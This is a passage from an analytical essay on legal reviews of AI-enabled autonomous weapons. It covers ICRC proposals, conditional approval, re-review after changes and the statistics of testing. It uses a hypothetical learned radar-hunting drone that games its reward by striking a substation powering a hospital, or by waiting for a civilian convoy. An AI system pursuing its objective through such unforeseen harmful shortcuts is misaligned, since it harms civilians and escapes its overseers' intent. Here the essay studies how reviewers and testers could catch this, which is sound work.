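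The reasoning is partly persuasive for the radar drones. A commander who launches them at radars and finds that they have attacked a substation has not directed them at a specific objective in any useful sense. But once a tester reads the log and reports this behavior, the commander can predict the strike, even though θ has not changed. Using the drones in that town might still be unlawful, but "indiscriminate by nature" no longer describes them well. Predictability depends partly on what people have found out, so more testing can improve it. The ICRC's argument is stronger for weapons so opaque that no practicable amount of testing would let a commander predict what they will do.

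Its argument about probabilities also needs a limit, because an objection to all probabilities would rule out artillery too. Artillery officers know only roughly where a shell will land, and they plan with figures for how widely shells scatter. Those figures are useful because, after corrections for wind and temperature, the gun behaves on the battlefield much as it did on the range. A probability for the drones is less useful if it comes from tests in towns unlike the one where the commander will use them. The objection should therefore apply only to probabilities that do not fit the conditions of use.

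The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects a user cannot predict with "a reasonable degree of certainty". It proposes limits on how long other autonomous weapons operate, how large an area they cover and how many strikes they make. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Users would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off wherever feasible. Under these rules, the drones could attack the radars but not the substation, which is at most a military objective because of its use. The limit on targets would protect the hospital only if engineers built that limit into the drones and testers confirmed that the drones obeyed it. A ban on using them near civilians might not be enough by itself, since a substation in an empty field can supply a hospital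 several kilometres away.

The ICRC still sees a role for reviews, and writes that a rigorous one should already lead states to impose many of these limits. It wants a treaty as well because states disagree about what existing law requires, and because some of the most successful bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, came before armies had fielded the weapon. In *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch also asks for a process to develop common good practices on testing and legal reviews.

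One can accept the technical argument without favouring a ban on unpredictable weapons. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that current AI is more opaque, more fragile in new conditions and more vulnerable to adversaries than earlier rule-based systems. It wants Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. An operator who had to approve each strike would at least see the substation on the screen before a drone hit it. But militaries want autonomy most where communications fail, and the group concedes that no human can act as a fail-safe there.

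States have yet to adopt a prohibition or agree to negotiate a binding one. They discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two allied groups urged its members to begin negotiations on a new protocol at their November 2026 conference. The members instead gave government experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to a Reuters account relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

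### The comparison with soldiers and older weapons

A common reply is that people and ordinary weapons are unpredictable too. Lord Houghton, a former head of the British armed forces, told Ovink at the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee hearing that a human being is sometimes "as vulnerable to not getting it right as the machine". He asked why the law should forbid a minister to delegate a task to a weapon if it was not a black box and constant evaluation had shown that its risk of breaking the law was acceptable. Ovink replied that this was "a very big 'if'". Their views were closer than this suggests, since Houghton had listed bans on black-box systems that even experts cannot understand as one possible route to compliance, though he thought states could adopt them without new law.

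Houghton's comparison shows that perfect predictability cannot be the standard. The ICRC accepted in 2019 that all autonomous weapons are unpredictable to some degree, because events in their surroundings trigger them. Soldiers misread orders, panic and fire on the wrong building. Human planners also attack power supplies, sometimes knowing who else will lose electricity. If a learned weapon caused less unlawful harm than the crews it replaced, a ban based only on its unpredictability could leave civilians worse off.

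Establishing that a weapon meets this condition is harder than the comparison implies. Suppose that human crews make an unlawful strike in 2 per cent of attacks, wherever they fight, while the drones always make one in towns where the substation supplies a hospital and never make one elsewhere. If 20 of 1,000 attacks take place in such towns, the crews and the drones would each make 20 unlawful strikes. But in a trial of 50 attacks on a range without a substation, the crews would make one on average and the drones none. The trial would favour the drones although their overall record was no better. Comparing error rates is fair only if the trials include the situations in which the weapon goes wrong, and finding those situations is the problem that the sceptics raised.

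How a weapon fails matters as well as how often. When Lord Grocott suggested to the witnesses that a bayonet, like any weapon, either works or does not, Ovink answered that a bayonet can fail in only a few ways, which the person holding it can anticipate. By contrast, a few stickers on a stop sign can make a self-driving car read it as something else. People can fail in more ways than a bayonet can, but officers have long experience of human mistakes. They can also tell a pilot to leave the substation alone and expect the pilot to understand why.

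The record of older autonomous weapons shows that reviewers can approve some of them with good reason, but it provides little evidence about reviewing a weapon that uses a learned policy in a town. Boulanin told the committee that the Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles, and the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that hunts radars, had most likely passed legal reviews, although he could not cite a recent review of an autonomous weapon. Both follow fixed rules. A Harpy homes in on radar emissions, so it could not discover that cutting the power was an easier way to silence a radar. The ICRC reported in 2019 that such weapons generally used simple software and that armed forces used them mostly in places with few civilians.

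Mines complicate the comparison with older weapons that some people use to defend learned weapons. A mine's mechanism is about as predictable as a weapon's can be, yet nobody can predict who will step on it. States restricted mines in 1980, tightened the rules in 1996 and drew up a treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 1997. This history supports the ICRC's view that predictable outcomes matter, and shows that knowing exactly how a weapon works does not guarantee them.

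Once testers find the substation habit, engineers can retrain the policy and install the corrected version in every drone, whereas an army cannot correct a bad habit in all its soldiers at once. Until then, every drone with the same policy may make the same unlawful choice when it meets the same conditions.

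## The case for approving only tested conditions and reviewing again after changes

Some lawyers think a reviewer can assess a weapon adequately without foreseeing every strategy it might use. In their view, a state should approve a weapon only for the conditions in which trials have shown how it behaves, and review it again when it changes. They can accept the sceptics' point that results from one kind of town are a poor guide to another, because the approval would cover only the kind of town tested.

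Buchan puts this view in legal terms. Because AI systems can be opaque, poorly trained for their surroundings and open to tampering, he places a heavy burden on technical experts to convince the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they fail, the reviewer may have to limit the weapon to defence, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to use under constant, direct human control. If such limits are technically impossible or prove inadequate, the reviewer may conclude that any use of the weapon would be unlawful.

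This burden suggests an answer to a question that Article 36 leaves open, which is what a state should do when it cannot tell whether using a weapon would be unlawful. On Buchan's approach, doubt counts against the weapon. The radar drones' makers have to show what the drones attack, even if nobody has proved that they will attack a substation. Until the makers can do so, the drones stay within narrow limits or in storage. But Buchan writes about what a reviewer "may" do and does not specify how much proof is enough, so a reviewer under pressure to approve could apply the same approach and accept very little proof.

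Conditional approval is an ordinary outcome of a review. Australia's guide for reviewers, which Buchan quotes, words it as "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". Goussac and Liivoja think that approvals of military AI should generally be conditional, because the lawfulness of many AI systems depends less on their design than on the circumstances of their use.

### An armed vehicle with a speed limit

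Buchan's main example is an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that selects and engages targets by pre-programmed criteria. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately when it travels slowly over stable ground in good weather, and far less accurately when it travels fast over unstable ground in bad weather. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist so that they send the vehicle out only in conditions where it can comply with the principle of distinction, instead of approving or rejecting it for all conditions.

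Speed, ground and weather, with two settings each, make eight combinations, and the results in the example cover two of them. A reviewer who applied the middle view strictly would approve the first combination, refuse the second and withhold approval for the other six until someone had tested them. A less strict reviewer might assume that a slow vehicle on stable ground also copes with rain. That may be reasonable, because engineers understand how rain and vibration degrade a camera's picture, and performance probably declines gradually as either gets worse. Buchan warns elsewhere in his article that a good test record without a technical explanation "may be more luck than judgement", but in this case an explanation is available.

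Varying the test conditions would not reveal the radar drones' fault. The drones recognize radars and substations without error but choose wrongly between them, so a tester would find that they performed well in all eight combinations of speed, ground and weather. The vehicle, by contrast, applies criteria that somebody wrote, and the open question is how accurately it applies them as conditions get worse.

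### Which conditions would have stopped the strike on the substation

Buchan cites a textbook by Marco Sassòli that distinguishes two ways to restrict a weapon. A state can give its forces specific instructions, or it can change the weapon's construction so that certain uses are impossible. Instructions affect where and when a commander launches the drones, but after launch only limits built into the drones have any effect, unless somebody supervises each strike.

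Suppose the substation is four kilometres from the nearest radar. A reviewer who knew nothing about the drones' strategy might attach any of the following conditions.

| Condition | Would it have stopped the strike? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders may launch the drones only against air-defence radars | No | The commander obeys, and the drones then choose the substation |
| Commanders may use the drones only in towns like the simulated one | No | The drones learned the strategy in that town |
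| The drones stop after 20 minutes | No, if they can reach the substation sooner | Nothing about the strategy requires a long attack |
| The drones make at most four strikes | No | The strategy needs only one |
| The drones may not strike within 500 metres of civilians | No, if nobody lives near the substation | The harm falls on hospital patients farther away |
| An operator approves each strike | Probably | The operator sees a substation on the screen, if the radio link holds |
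| A drone can detonate only within 150 metres of a listed radar | Yes | The substation is outside every permitted area |

Most of these conditions limit place, time or the kind of target the commander has in mind, and the drones' strategy fits inside them.

The last condition is the best evidence for the middle view. It excludes the substation even though nobody who wrote it had thought about electricity. A list of permitted targets protects everything not on it, including things people would forget to put on a list of forbidden targets. Engineers can also write this limit as ordinary code that blocks the policy's command to detonate, and testers can check a short rule about distance much more thoroughly than they can check θ.

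The limit fails if a radar moves after the planners make the list, or if jamming causes a drone to mistake its position. It also takes away some of a learned policy's freedom to find new tactics, the freedom that made it attractive to the armed forces.

Drones can still use other unexpected strategies inside the permitted area. The drones that learned to wait for a civilian convoy strike only radars, so a rule about distance from a radar would not stop them. The alarm on training scores would not go off either, because their scores are no higher than those for a perfect attack on radars. Engineers would have to limit how long a drone may wait, or forbid it to detonate while vehicles are close. But each limit requires a sensor that can detect when it applies, so a rule about civilian vehicles would not work on drones that cannot recognize them.

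Adding a limit can also invalidate earlier test results. If engineers install the 150-metre rule after training, the drones may still fly to the substation but be unable to detonate there. The engineers would then have to retrain the policy, which would again be optimised for reward, now within the new limits. The old results would no longer describe the drones, and the reviewer would have to decide whether the retrained drones counted as a different weapon.

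### What counts as a change

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and states commonly read the word to include some modified ones. A Belgian armed forces official said at an event covered by the ICRC that his country reviews weapons already in its arsenal when a modification alters their function. The dispute is over how large a change must be to require a review, and whether reviews should continue even without a change.

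Buchan argues that a weapon needs a new review only after a material change, and that reviewers must decide case by case whether a change is material. If a state modifies software that defends its own networks so that the software can also pursue attackers into their networks, the state must review it again. Making an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter to save fuel does not materially change what it does, so the drone needs no new review. Buchan rejects the suggestion by some states and scholars that AI weapons need continuous review throughout their lives.

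Australia is one of those states, and its guide extends the review of autonomous weapons from inception, through acquisition, to use in service. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), Copeland divides the work into three stages. The informative stage is for telling designers what the law requires, the determinative stage for deciding whether the weapon is lawful before any use in conflict, and the governance stage for monitoring its legality afterwards. Sanders and Copeland had argued that the usual review during acquisition was too narrow for autonomous weapons, which needed an ongoing process involving several disciplines.

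The radar drones show a problem with Buchan's second example. Suppose they can divert up to three kilometres from their route, and the nearest substation is four kilometres off it. They attack radars in every test. Engineers then fit a lighter airframe, which they would describe as a fuel saving. The drones can now divert five kilometres, and under the same policy they start attacking the substation.

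A better test of materiality would compare the behaviour of the old and new versions. Engineers could run both through the same 500 scenarios and send the reviewer every scenario in which they selected different targets. If there were 12, a lawyer could examine them all in a day or two. The test would miss differences that appeared only in other scenarios, but it would catch many changes that look trivial on paper.

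The main practical objection to frequent reviews is that they take time. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, both US Army officers, describe a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the sensors of autonomous weapons no longer recognize them. Forces might need to update the software within hours. Under an Army regulation, substantially changing a fielded weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the original legal opinion, and a single central office must review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough think that this office could not keep pace with innovation like that in Ukraine. The ICRC has taken up the same problem, convening an expert exchange in Kyiv in April 2026 on how to review weapons when development and modification are decentralized, according to HLS PILAC, a Harvard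 programme on law and armed conflict.

McKee and Colclough would let lawyers in army units conduct preliminary reviews. Commanders in a theatre of war, with their legal staff, could also review modifications to a weapon after headquarters had approved its basic version. McKee and Colclough want the Army to decide when retraining a lawful weapon on new enemy tactics requires a new review. Retraining deserves particular caution because it may change more than how the weapon recognizes tanks. A lawyer in the field could reasonably approve the update within hours if engineers had changed only the component that recognizes objects and a comparison of the old and new versions showed no other differences. Without that comparison, the lawyer would be relying on a programmer's description of the update.

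### A new strategy in an unchanged weapon

Suppose instead that nobody modifies the drones. They pass their review, enter service and destroy a substation in their third operation, and an analyst works out that they were already biased toward substations when they were approved. Under Buchan's test there has been no material change, because θ and the airframe are the same as on the day of approval. The Army regulation also seems not to apply, since it concerns modifications by soldiers.

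Buchan holds that a state must review a weapon again when the state's obligations under international law change, even if the weapon is the same. He does not extend this to cases where the first review described the weapon's behaviour wrongly, and the word "new" fits those cases awkwardly. But a review compares facts about a weapon with the law, so if a change in the law requires a second review, the discovery that the facts were wrong should too.

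One could also treat the strategy as a new method of warfare. Buchan's definition of a method excludes particular tactics, so a single unexpected strike hardly qualifies. But if commanders learn that the drones do this and keep launching them, disabling air defences by cutting a town's electricity becomes a regular way their forces fight, and the case for reviewing it is much stronger.

A legal basis that does not require a weapon to be new may be more useful. Goussac and Liivoja point to the duty to ensure respect for IHL in Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which they read as including a duty of due diligence. Article 36 concerns new weapons and the period before their use. Common Article 1 has neither limit, so they consider it a more natural basis for reviewing systems whose functioning or expected effects may change after fielding. Buchan reads the duty more narrowly, as a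 duty to review a weapon before it enters service, so the two readings differ on what the state must do after the third operation.

The middle view can avoid most of this dispute if the reviewer limits the approval to behaviour that tests have shown. A strike on a substation then falls outside the approval, whether or not the drones are "new", and commanders would have to stop using them or return to the reviewer. The approval could also require a new review if there is evidence of harm, as the campaign group Article 36 recommends. But someone would still have to notice what the drones had done. A tired unit has little reason to investigate a successful attack that left four radars off and five drones left over.

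### Weapons that keep learning

A weapon that keeps learning after it is fielded can change without anyone deciding to modify it. Many lawyers have proposed repeated reviews in the field as a solution. The state would certify the weapon for a limited set of scenarios, monitor its conduct in operations and review it again at intervals. The main objection is that Article 36 aims to prevent unlawful weapons from reaching the battlefield, whereas a weapon that learns a new behaviour between reviews may use that behaviour in combat before anyone has reviewed it.

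Legal scholars who defend field reviews accept the objection and use it to set a limit. They say each review must cover the weapon's present behaviour and any behaviour it might reasonably adopt before the next review. Reviewers must also be sufficiently certain that the weapon will stay within that range until then. If both conditions hold, the whole series of reviews can satisfy Article 36. How much learning the law permits then depends on how much legal risk the learning creates.

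Suppose that reviewers examine the radar drones every 30 days and that the drones can learn only to adjust their height and speed on approach. A reviewer can test the extremes of both and decide whether anything in between would endanger civilians. If the drones can also learn which objects to attack, the reviewer must foresee on the first day every preference they might develop by the thirtieth, which the sceptics consider impossible. Field reviews are therefore lawful mainly for weapons that engineers have prevented from learning much of legal importance.

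Some of the same scholars would not require a new review when a weapon becomes more efficient at a fixed task. A gun that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle is still locating and shooting the same targets. The substation strategy would also pass a test based on efficiency alone, because the drones' task is still to silence radars and fewer drones are now lost. The scholars therefore add that learning must not increase the risk of unlawful conduct, for example by leading the gun to engage targets closer to civilians than its original review assumed.

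That condition excludes the substation strategy, but someone has to assess the legal risk before deciding whether to hold a review, and that assessment is a large part of a review. The rule saves work only where engineers can express the risk as something the weapon measures, such as its distance from civilians, and block any learning that would breach a limit on that measurement. Researchers are also working on systems that would report their own changes and signal when a review might be due.

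Field reviews also raise practical problems. Reviewers would need software experts, equipment and access to the weapons during combat. If 24 drones learn separately, the state has 24 policies to review. Engineers could combine what the drones learned into a single update, test it away from the front and install it in every drone, but that amounts to retraining followed by an ordinary review, with the delay that learning in the field was meant to avoid.

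### The comparison with cyber weapons

Armed forces already have to review cyber weapons that change quickly. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano suggest that reviewers of military AI draw on that experience. Forces generally build a cyber tool for a particular operation or target and may have to modify it often, even during hostilities. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, recommends a new review after "significant changes" but not after minor ones that don't change the tool's operational effects. Buchan relies on the same passage. Because it focuses on effects, it would call for a new review of the lighter airframe that brought substations within the drones' reach.

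Germany reviews cyber tools alongside the planning of operations and combines the review with the duty to take precautions. Vestner and Borgesano think this could be a useful model for AI. A military lawyer who reviewed the radar drones before each attack could look at a map of the town and ask what the substation supplies. This is an advantage over a single review years earlier, but only if the lawyer knows from the test log that the drones attack substations. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field will always have the technical knowledge to review AI systems, so reviews before each operation would have to add to the central review rather than replace it.

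Cyber weapons also offer a precedent for limits built into the weapon. *Legal review of cyber weapons*, a teaching scenario from CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, concerns malware that is not expected to do physical damage unless it detects a particular industrial controller, a small computer that runs machinery. This condition resembles the rule that lets a drone detonate only near a listed radar. A reviewer can read and test either condition, whatever the rest of the software does.

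The comparison with malware does not hold for the steps before detonation. Programmers write ordinary malware step by step, so a reviewer with access to the code can follow how it reaches the controller. The 150-metre rule governs only detonation, and the drones learn everything they do before that, including whether to wait for a convoy. A cyber reviewer can also often examine one tool against one intended target, while the reviewer of the radar drones must assess a single policy that forces may use in hundreds of towns.

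## How much a limited number of test scenarios can show

A state that approves the radar drones only for tested conditions still has to decide how much testing is enough. Testers can run a limited number of simulated attacks and far fewer live ones, so they may miss a strategy that the drones rarely use. They can use basic probability to calculate their chance of seeing such a strategy and, if it has not appeared, to estimate an upper limit on how often the drones use it.

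### The chance of catching a strategy

Suppose the drones use some unexpected strategy in a fraction p of attacks, and an evaluator who watches such an attack recognizes the problem with probability d. One test run exposes the strategy with probability pd and fails to expose it with probability 1 − pd. If the runs are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − pd)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

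1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

If the drones use a strategy once in 1,000 attacks (p = 0.001), a programme of 1,000 runs with a perfect evaluator (d = 1) has a 63 per cent chance of catching it. The strategy occurs once per programme on average, but in more than a third of programmes it never occurs. If the evaluator recognizes it only one time in five (d = 0.2), the chance drops to 18 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, testers would need about 3,000 runs with the perfect evaluator and 15,000 with the weaker one.

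When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product of n, p and d, so raising d from 0.2 to 1 helps as much as running five times as many tests. Raising d is usually cheaper too, because logging the objects that each drone could have attacked costs much less than 12,000 extra runs, at least if those runs are slow.

The formula also treats every occurrence as a fresh chance to recognize the strategy, which is optimistic, because an evaluator who takes the first strike on a substation for a clever shot will probably think the same of the second. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the evaluator understands the strategy well enough to object, and that their understanding doesn't change from run to run. The evaluator then has only a 13 per cent chance of catching it in 1,000 runs, and no number of runs can raise that above 20 per cent. Repetition might also help if someone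 looks at the log as a whole and becomes suspicious of a pattern.

A second evaluator may add less than one would hope. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson on 27 separately written versions of one program. Given a million test inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) suggests that this happens because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Similarly, some strategies are probably harder than others for every evaluator to recognize, and a second evaluator is least likely to catch those.

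### What a clean record rules out

When n runs have passed without the strategy appearing, testers can calculate how often the drones might still use it. Assume for now that evaluators recognize it whenever it occurs. A strategy with rate p would produce n clean runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often reject any rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time, so the highest rate they cannot reject satisfies:

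(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, known as the rule of three, is the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of something that has not happened in n runs.

Thirty clean live trials therefore exclude only rates above about 1 in 10. A thousand clean runs exclude rates above about 1 in 333, and excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, forces that made 20,000 attacks would see the strategy twice on average. The true rate could also be zero, since 3/n is only an upper limit.

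A clean test record shows less when evaluators can miss unexpected strategies, because it limits only how often such strategies both occur and are noticed. If evaluators notice them 20% of the time, 30,000 clean runs exclude only rates above 1 in 2,000. At that rate, 20,000 attacks would produce ten cases on average.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour. The task is manageable for injuries or crashes, which are more common, because a few million miles without one would be enough.

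Estimating a rate takes far more testing than putting an upper bound on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate to within 20 per cent would require observing 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. By the same method, if drones used a strategy once in 10,000 attacks, testers would need about 960,000 runs to estimate its rate to within 20 per cent. Car makers can compare their results with the human death rate, but IHL sets no number with which weapons reviewers could compare their upper bound of 3/n.

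### How scenarios multiply

Testers can try to cover scenarios systematically instead of drawing them at random. Suppose ten factors describe an attack, including the weather, the density of traffic, the distance to the nearest substation and the radars' power source, and each factor has five levels. That gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, scenarios. If an attack lasts 20 minutes and the simulator runs in real time, one machine would take about 370 years to play each scenario once. An eleventh factor with five levels would multiply the total by five.

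Combinatorial testing reduces the number of runs by covering every combination of levels within each small group of factors, rather than across all ten. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and with five levels per factor each pair has 25 combinations, which makes 1,125 to cover. Each run covers 45 of them, and a standard design covers all 1,125 in 50 runs. Taking three factors at a time gives 15,000 combinations, which 625 runs can cover.

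This can work very well when a strategy depends on only two factors. If the drones attack the substation whenever it is close enough and the radars run on mains power, the 50 runs are certain to include that combination. But if the drones attack it only when there is also rain and heavy traffic, the strategy depends on four factors. Four factors have 625 combinations of levels, of which 50 runs can include at most 50, or 8 per cent. A thousand runs drawn at random would have an 80 per cent chance of including the one that triggers the attack.

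Designed experiments also save runs, by using a set of scenarios that lets testers separate the effect of each factor from the others. Ten factors at two levels each give 1,024 scenarios, but a standard design of 128 runs is enough to estimate the effect of every factor and every pair, provided that larger combinations matter little. That assumption is reasonable for a camera whose range shortens as rain gets heavier, but less so for a learned choice between targets. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software failures tend to come from specific combinations of events that nobody would think of, rather than from too much of some identifiable stress, so engineers cannot assume that software behaves similarly at two tested points and between them.

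Neither method covers a factor that testers left off the list. If the list omits which buildings the substation supplies, none of the 9,765,625 scenarios will show whether a hospital lost power.

### Repeated towns, changed policies and an enemy who adapts

The formula and the rule of three hold only if the runs are independent, the policy stays the same, and testers sample scenarios in the proportions that forces will encounter in use. Each condition is easy to break without noticing.

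Suppose the drones always misbehave in one town in a hundred and never in the others. A thousand runs in a thousand different towns would almost certainly include one of these towns. If testers instead build ten towns and run each one a hundred times, varying only the wind and the starting positions, they have a 9.6 per cent chance of including one. The test report would list 1,000 runs in both cases, but for any strategy that depends on the town, the second programme has a sample size of ten.

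Retraining breaks the second condition. Littlewood and Strigini note that fixing one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They see no way to gain high confidence in the fix except to run the corrected program for a long time without failure. If engineers penalize strikes on substations and retrain the drones, the earlier policy's 30,000 clean runs count for much less as evidence about the new policy, or for nothing. Even if a policy's parameters are fixed, its behavior can change if the weapon has a memory. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, observe this of AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with the help of software tools. An agent that has stored what it learned since testing is no longer quite the system that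 testers examined, even if nobody has declared a change.

The third condition matters most for weapons. Suppose testers make 30,000 clean runs, of which 300 take place in towns with a substation within the drones' reach. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 for the whole set, but only 1 in 100 for those 300 runs. If half of a campaign's 20,000 attacks then take place in such towns, the tests cannot rule out 100 strikes on substations, whereas applying the overall bound to the whole campaign would give a maximum of two. Testers can avoid this error by calculating the bound separately for each type of town, and a reviewer can reasonably demand that they do, but testers still need to know which types matter.

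An enemy makes it almost impossible for test scenarios to be representative of combat, because the enemy helps to decide what situations the drones will face. After a few attacks, air-defence crews might work out that the drones prefer substations and connect their radars to one that also supplies a hospital. A situation that came up once in 10,000 test runs could then come up in every attack. The average rate of unlawful behaviour in testing would then be of little use to a commander, who needs to know whether any situation exists in which the drones behave unlawfully. Testers can establish this better by deliberately searching for such situations than by sampling at random.

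### Lessons from aircraft software

Aircraft software engineers met these limits decades ago. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a flight-control system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Running one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that tests cannot establish reliability at that level. They assumed a constant failure probability per input, and noted that if it varied during a flight, testers would need even more runs to measure it at each stage.

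Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failure. If the observer knows nothing else about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who knows nothing about the drones except that they have completed 30,000 clean runs should put the chance that 20,000 attacks will pass without the strategy appearing at 30,000/50,000, or 60 per cent, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that it will appear at least once.

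How far these results apply to weapons depends on how low a failure rate is required. Both papers concern rates far lower than anyone is likely to ask of a drone, and Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones because old, simple designs leave their users exposed to the enemy. Excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs, which is a lot of testing but far less than a million years of it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software in the most critical category, while recognizing that it can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability. The old papers show that test runs alone cannot justify claiming a near-zero rate of unlawful strategies, but they do not show that testing a learned weapon is pointless.

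### Common strategies, fast simulators and prior knowledge

Defenders of testing can reply that the strategies testers miss are mostly the ones that matter least. If the drones can reach a substation in half of all test runs and attack it whenever they can, even an evaluator who recognizes the problem one time in five has a 99 per cent chance of catching it within 44 runs, assuming each run gives an independent chance. The following table shows the trade-off for 1,000 test runs followed by 20,000 attacks, assuming that evaluators recognize the strategy whenever they see it and that engineers then remove it.

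| How often the drones use the strategy | Chance that 1,000 runs miss it | Average uses in 20,000 attacks if missed | Average uses, allowing for the chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 200 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 20 | 7.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The worst strategy is one that the drones use about once in as many attacks as there were test runs, because the tests can miss it and it is still common enough to recur in use. With 30,000 runs, the highest value in the last column would fall from 7.4 to about 0.25. This is a good argument for large test programmes and answers much of the sceptics' case where war resembles the tests, but it does not help with a strategy that is rare in tests but common in war.

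The table also covers only one strategy, and a weapon may have several. Littlewood and Strigini describe a law of diminishing returns, in which testing finds the frequent faults first and many rare ones remain. In one command and control system, total testing time grew nearly 12-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Faster simulation also makes more tests possible. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time gets through a 20-minute attack in 1.2 seconds, so 30,000 runs take ten hours. The full set of 9,765,625 scenarios takes 136 days on one machine, or less than a day and a half on a hundred. This can provide enough runs for drones, but not for targets as strict as those in aviation. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program handling one input a minute, tested at 1,000 times its normal speed,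 would need 42 years of testing to find the last fault keeping it from a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

Butler and Finelli observe that testers must still decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. An evaluator who spent five minutes on each of 30,000 runs would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Software that flags every strike on anything other than a radar would remove most of that work and catch the substation strategy each time. It would not flag drones that wait for a civilian convoy and then hit a radar, because someone has to think of a problem before a program can look for it. A fast simulator is also useful only to the extent that its model of the town is accurate.

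The most important reply is that reviewers always have some prior knowledge. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list by someone who had co-written a reply to Kalra and Paddock, argued that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions, so it makes sense to calculate how much test driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. In Littlewood and Strigini's general formula, prior knowledge can count as extra clean test runs. If a reviewer's knowledge of the drones is worth another 70,000 clean runs, the chance of 20,000 attacks without the strategy rises from 60 to 83 per cent.

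The 70,000 is hard to justify. The post's author accepted that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one had before. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of testers who run a program for 1,000 hours and want to conclude that it will probably last a million. They can do so only if they more or less believed it already. A developer's good record doesn't add much either. If eight earlier weapons built by the same method turned out well, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the ninth will also turn out well at 90 per cent, provided it is really similar to the others.

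Prior knowledge about the radar drones can replace many tests of some parts of the system but few tests of others. Engineers can read the 150-metre detonation rule, so a few hundred tests would reasonably satisfy them that it works. They have no comparable understanding of how the policy chooses among actions. Before training, the designers would have been confident that the drones would attack radars, and a reviewer who treated that confidence as equivalent to 70,000 test runs without a failure would have been badly misled.

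### Current guidance on how much to test

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) accepts that complete testing is impossible, calling the number of possible interactions between an autonomous system and the world "unmanageably large". It describes simulations that can examine trillions of scenarios, but warns that methods able to cover so many do so by simplifying, while the most accurate tests are too slow and expensive to cover many. It adds that some decision software runs only in real time, so speeding up the simulation can make the results less realistic.

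The guidebook recommends starting with large batches of cheap experiments on single components, using the results to discard conditions that would teach testers little, and keeping the expensive tests for the rest. The conditions it considers uninformative include those in which the system is already known to succeed easily. Discarding these is sensible for measuring performance, but it could hide a learned strategy. The radar drones succeed most easily in towns with a substation within reach, where one drone silences all four radars. If testers discarded the easy towns, they would lose the ones where the drones misbehave. They could prevent this by checking how the drones succeeded before discarding any conditions.

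The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It lists combinatorial testing among the methods testers should use, and ties the scope of testing to the risk to the user and the mission. But as issued in December 2024, it does not apply to reinforcement learning, and the department said it would update the manual when test procedures for such systems mature. A reinforcement learning policy steers the radar drones, so their makers would still have to satisfy Directive 3000.09, but without the manual's guidance on how to do it.

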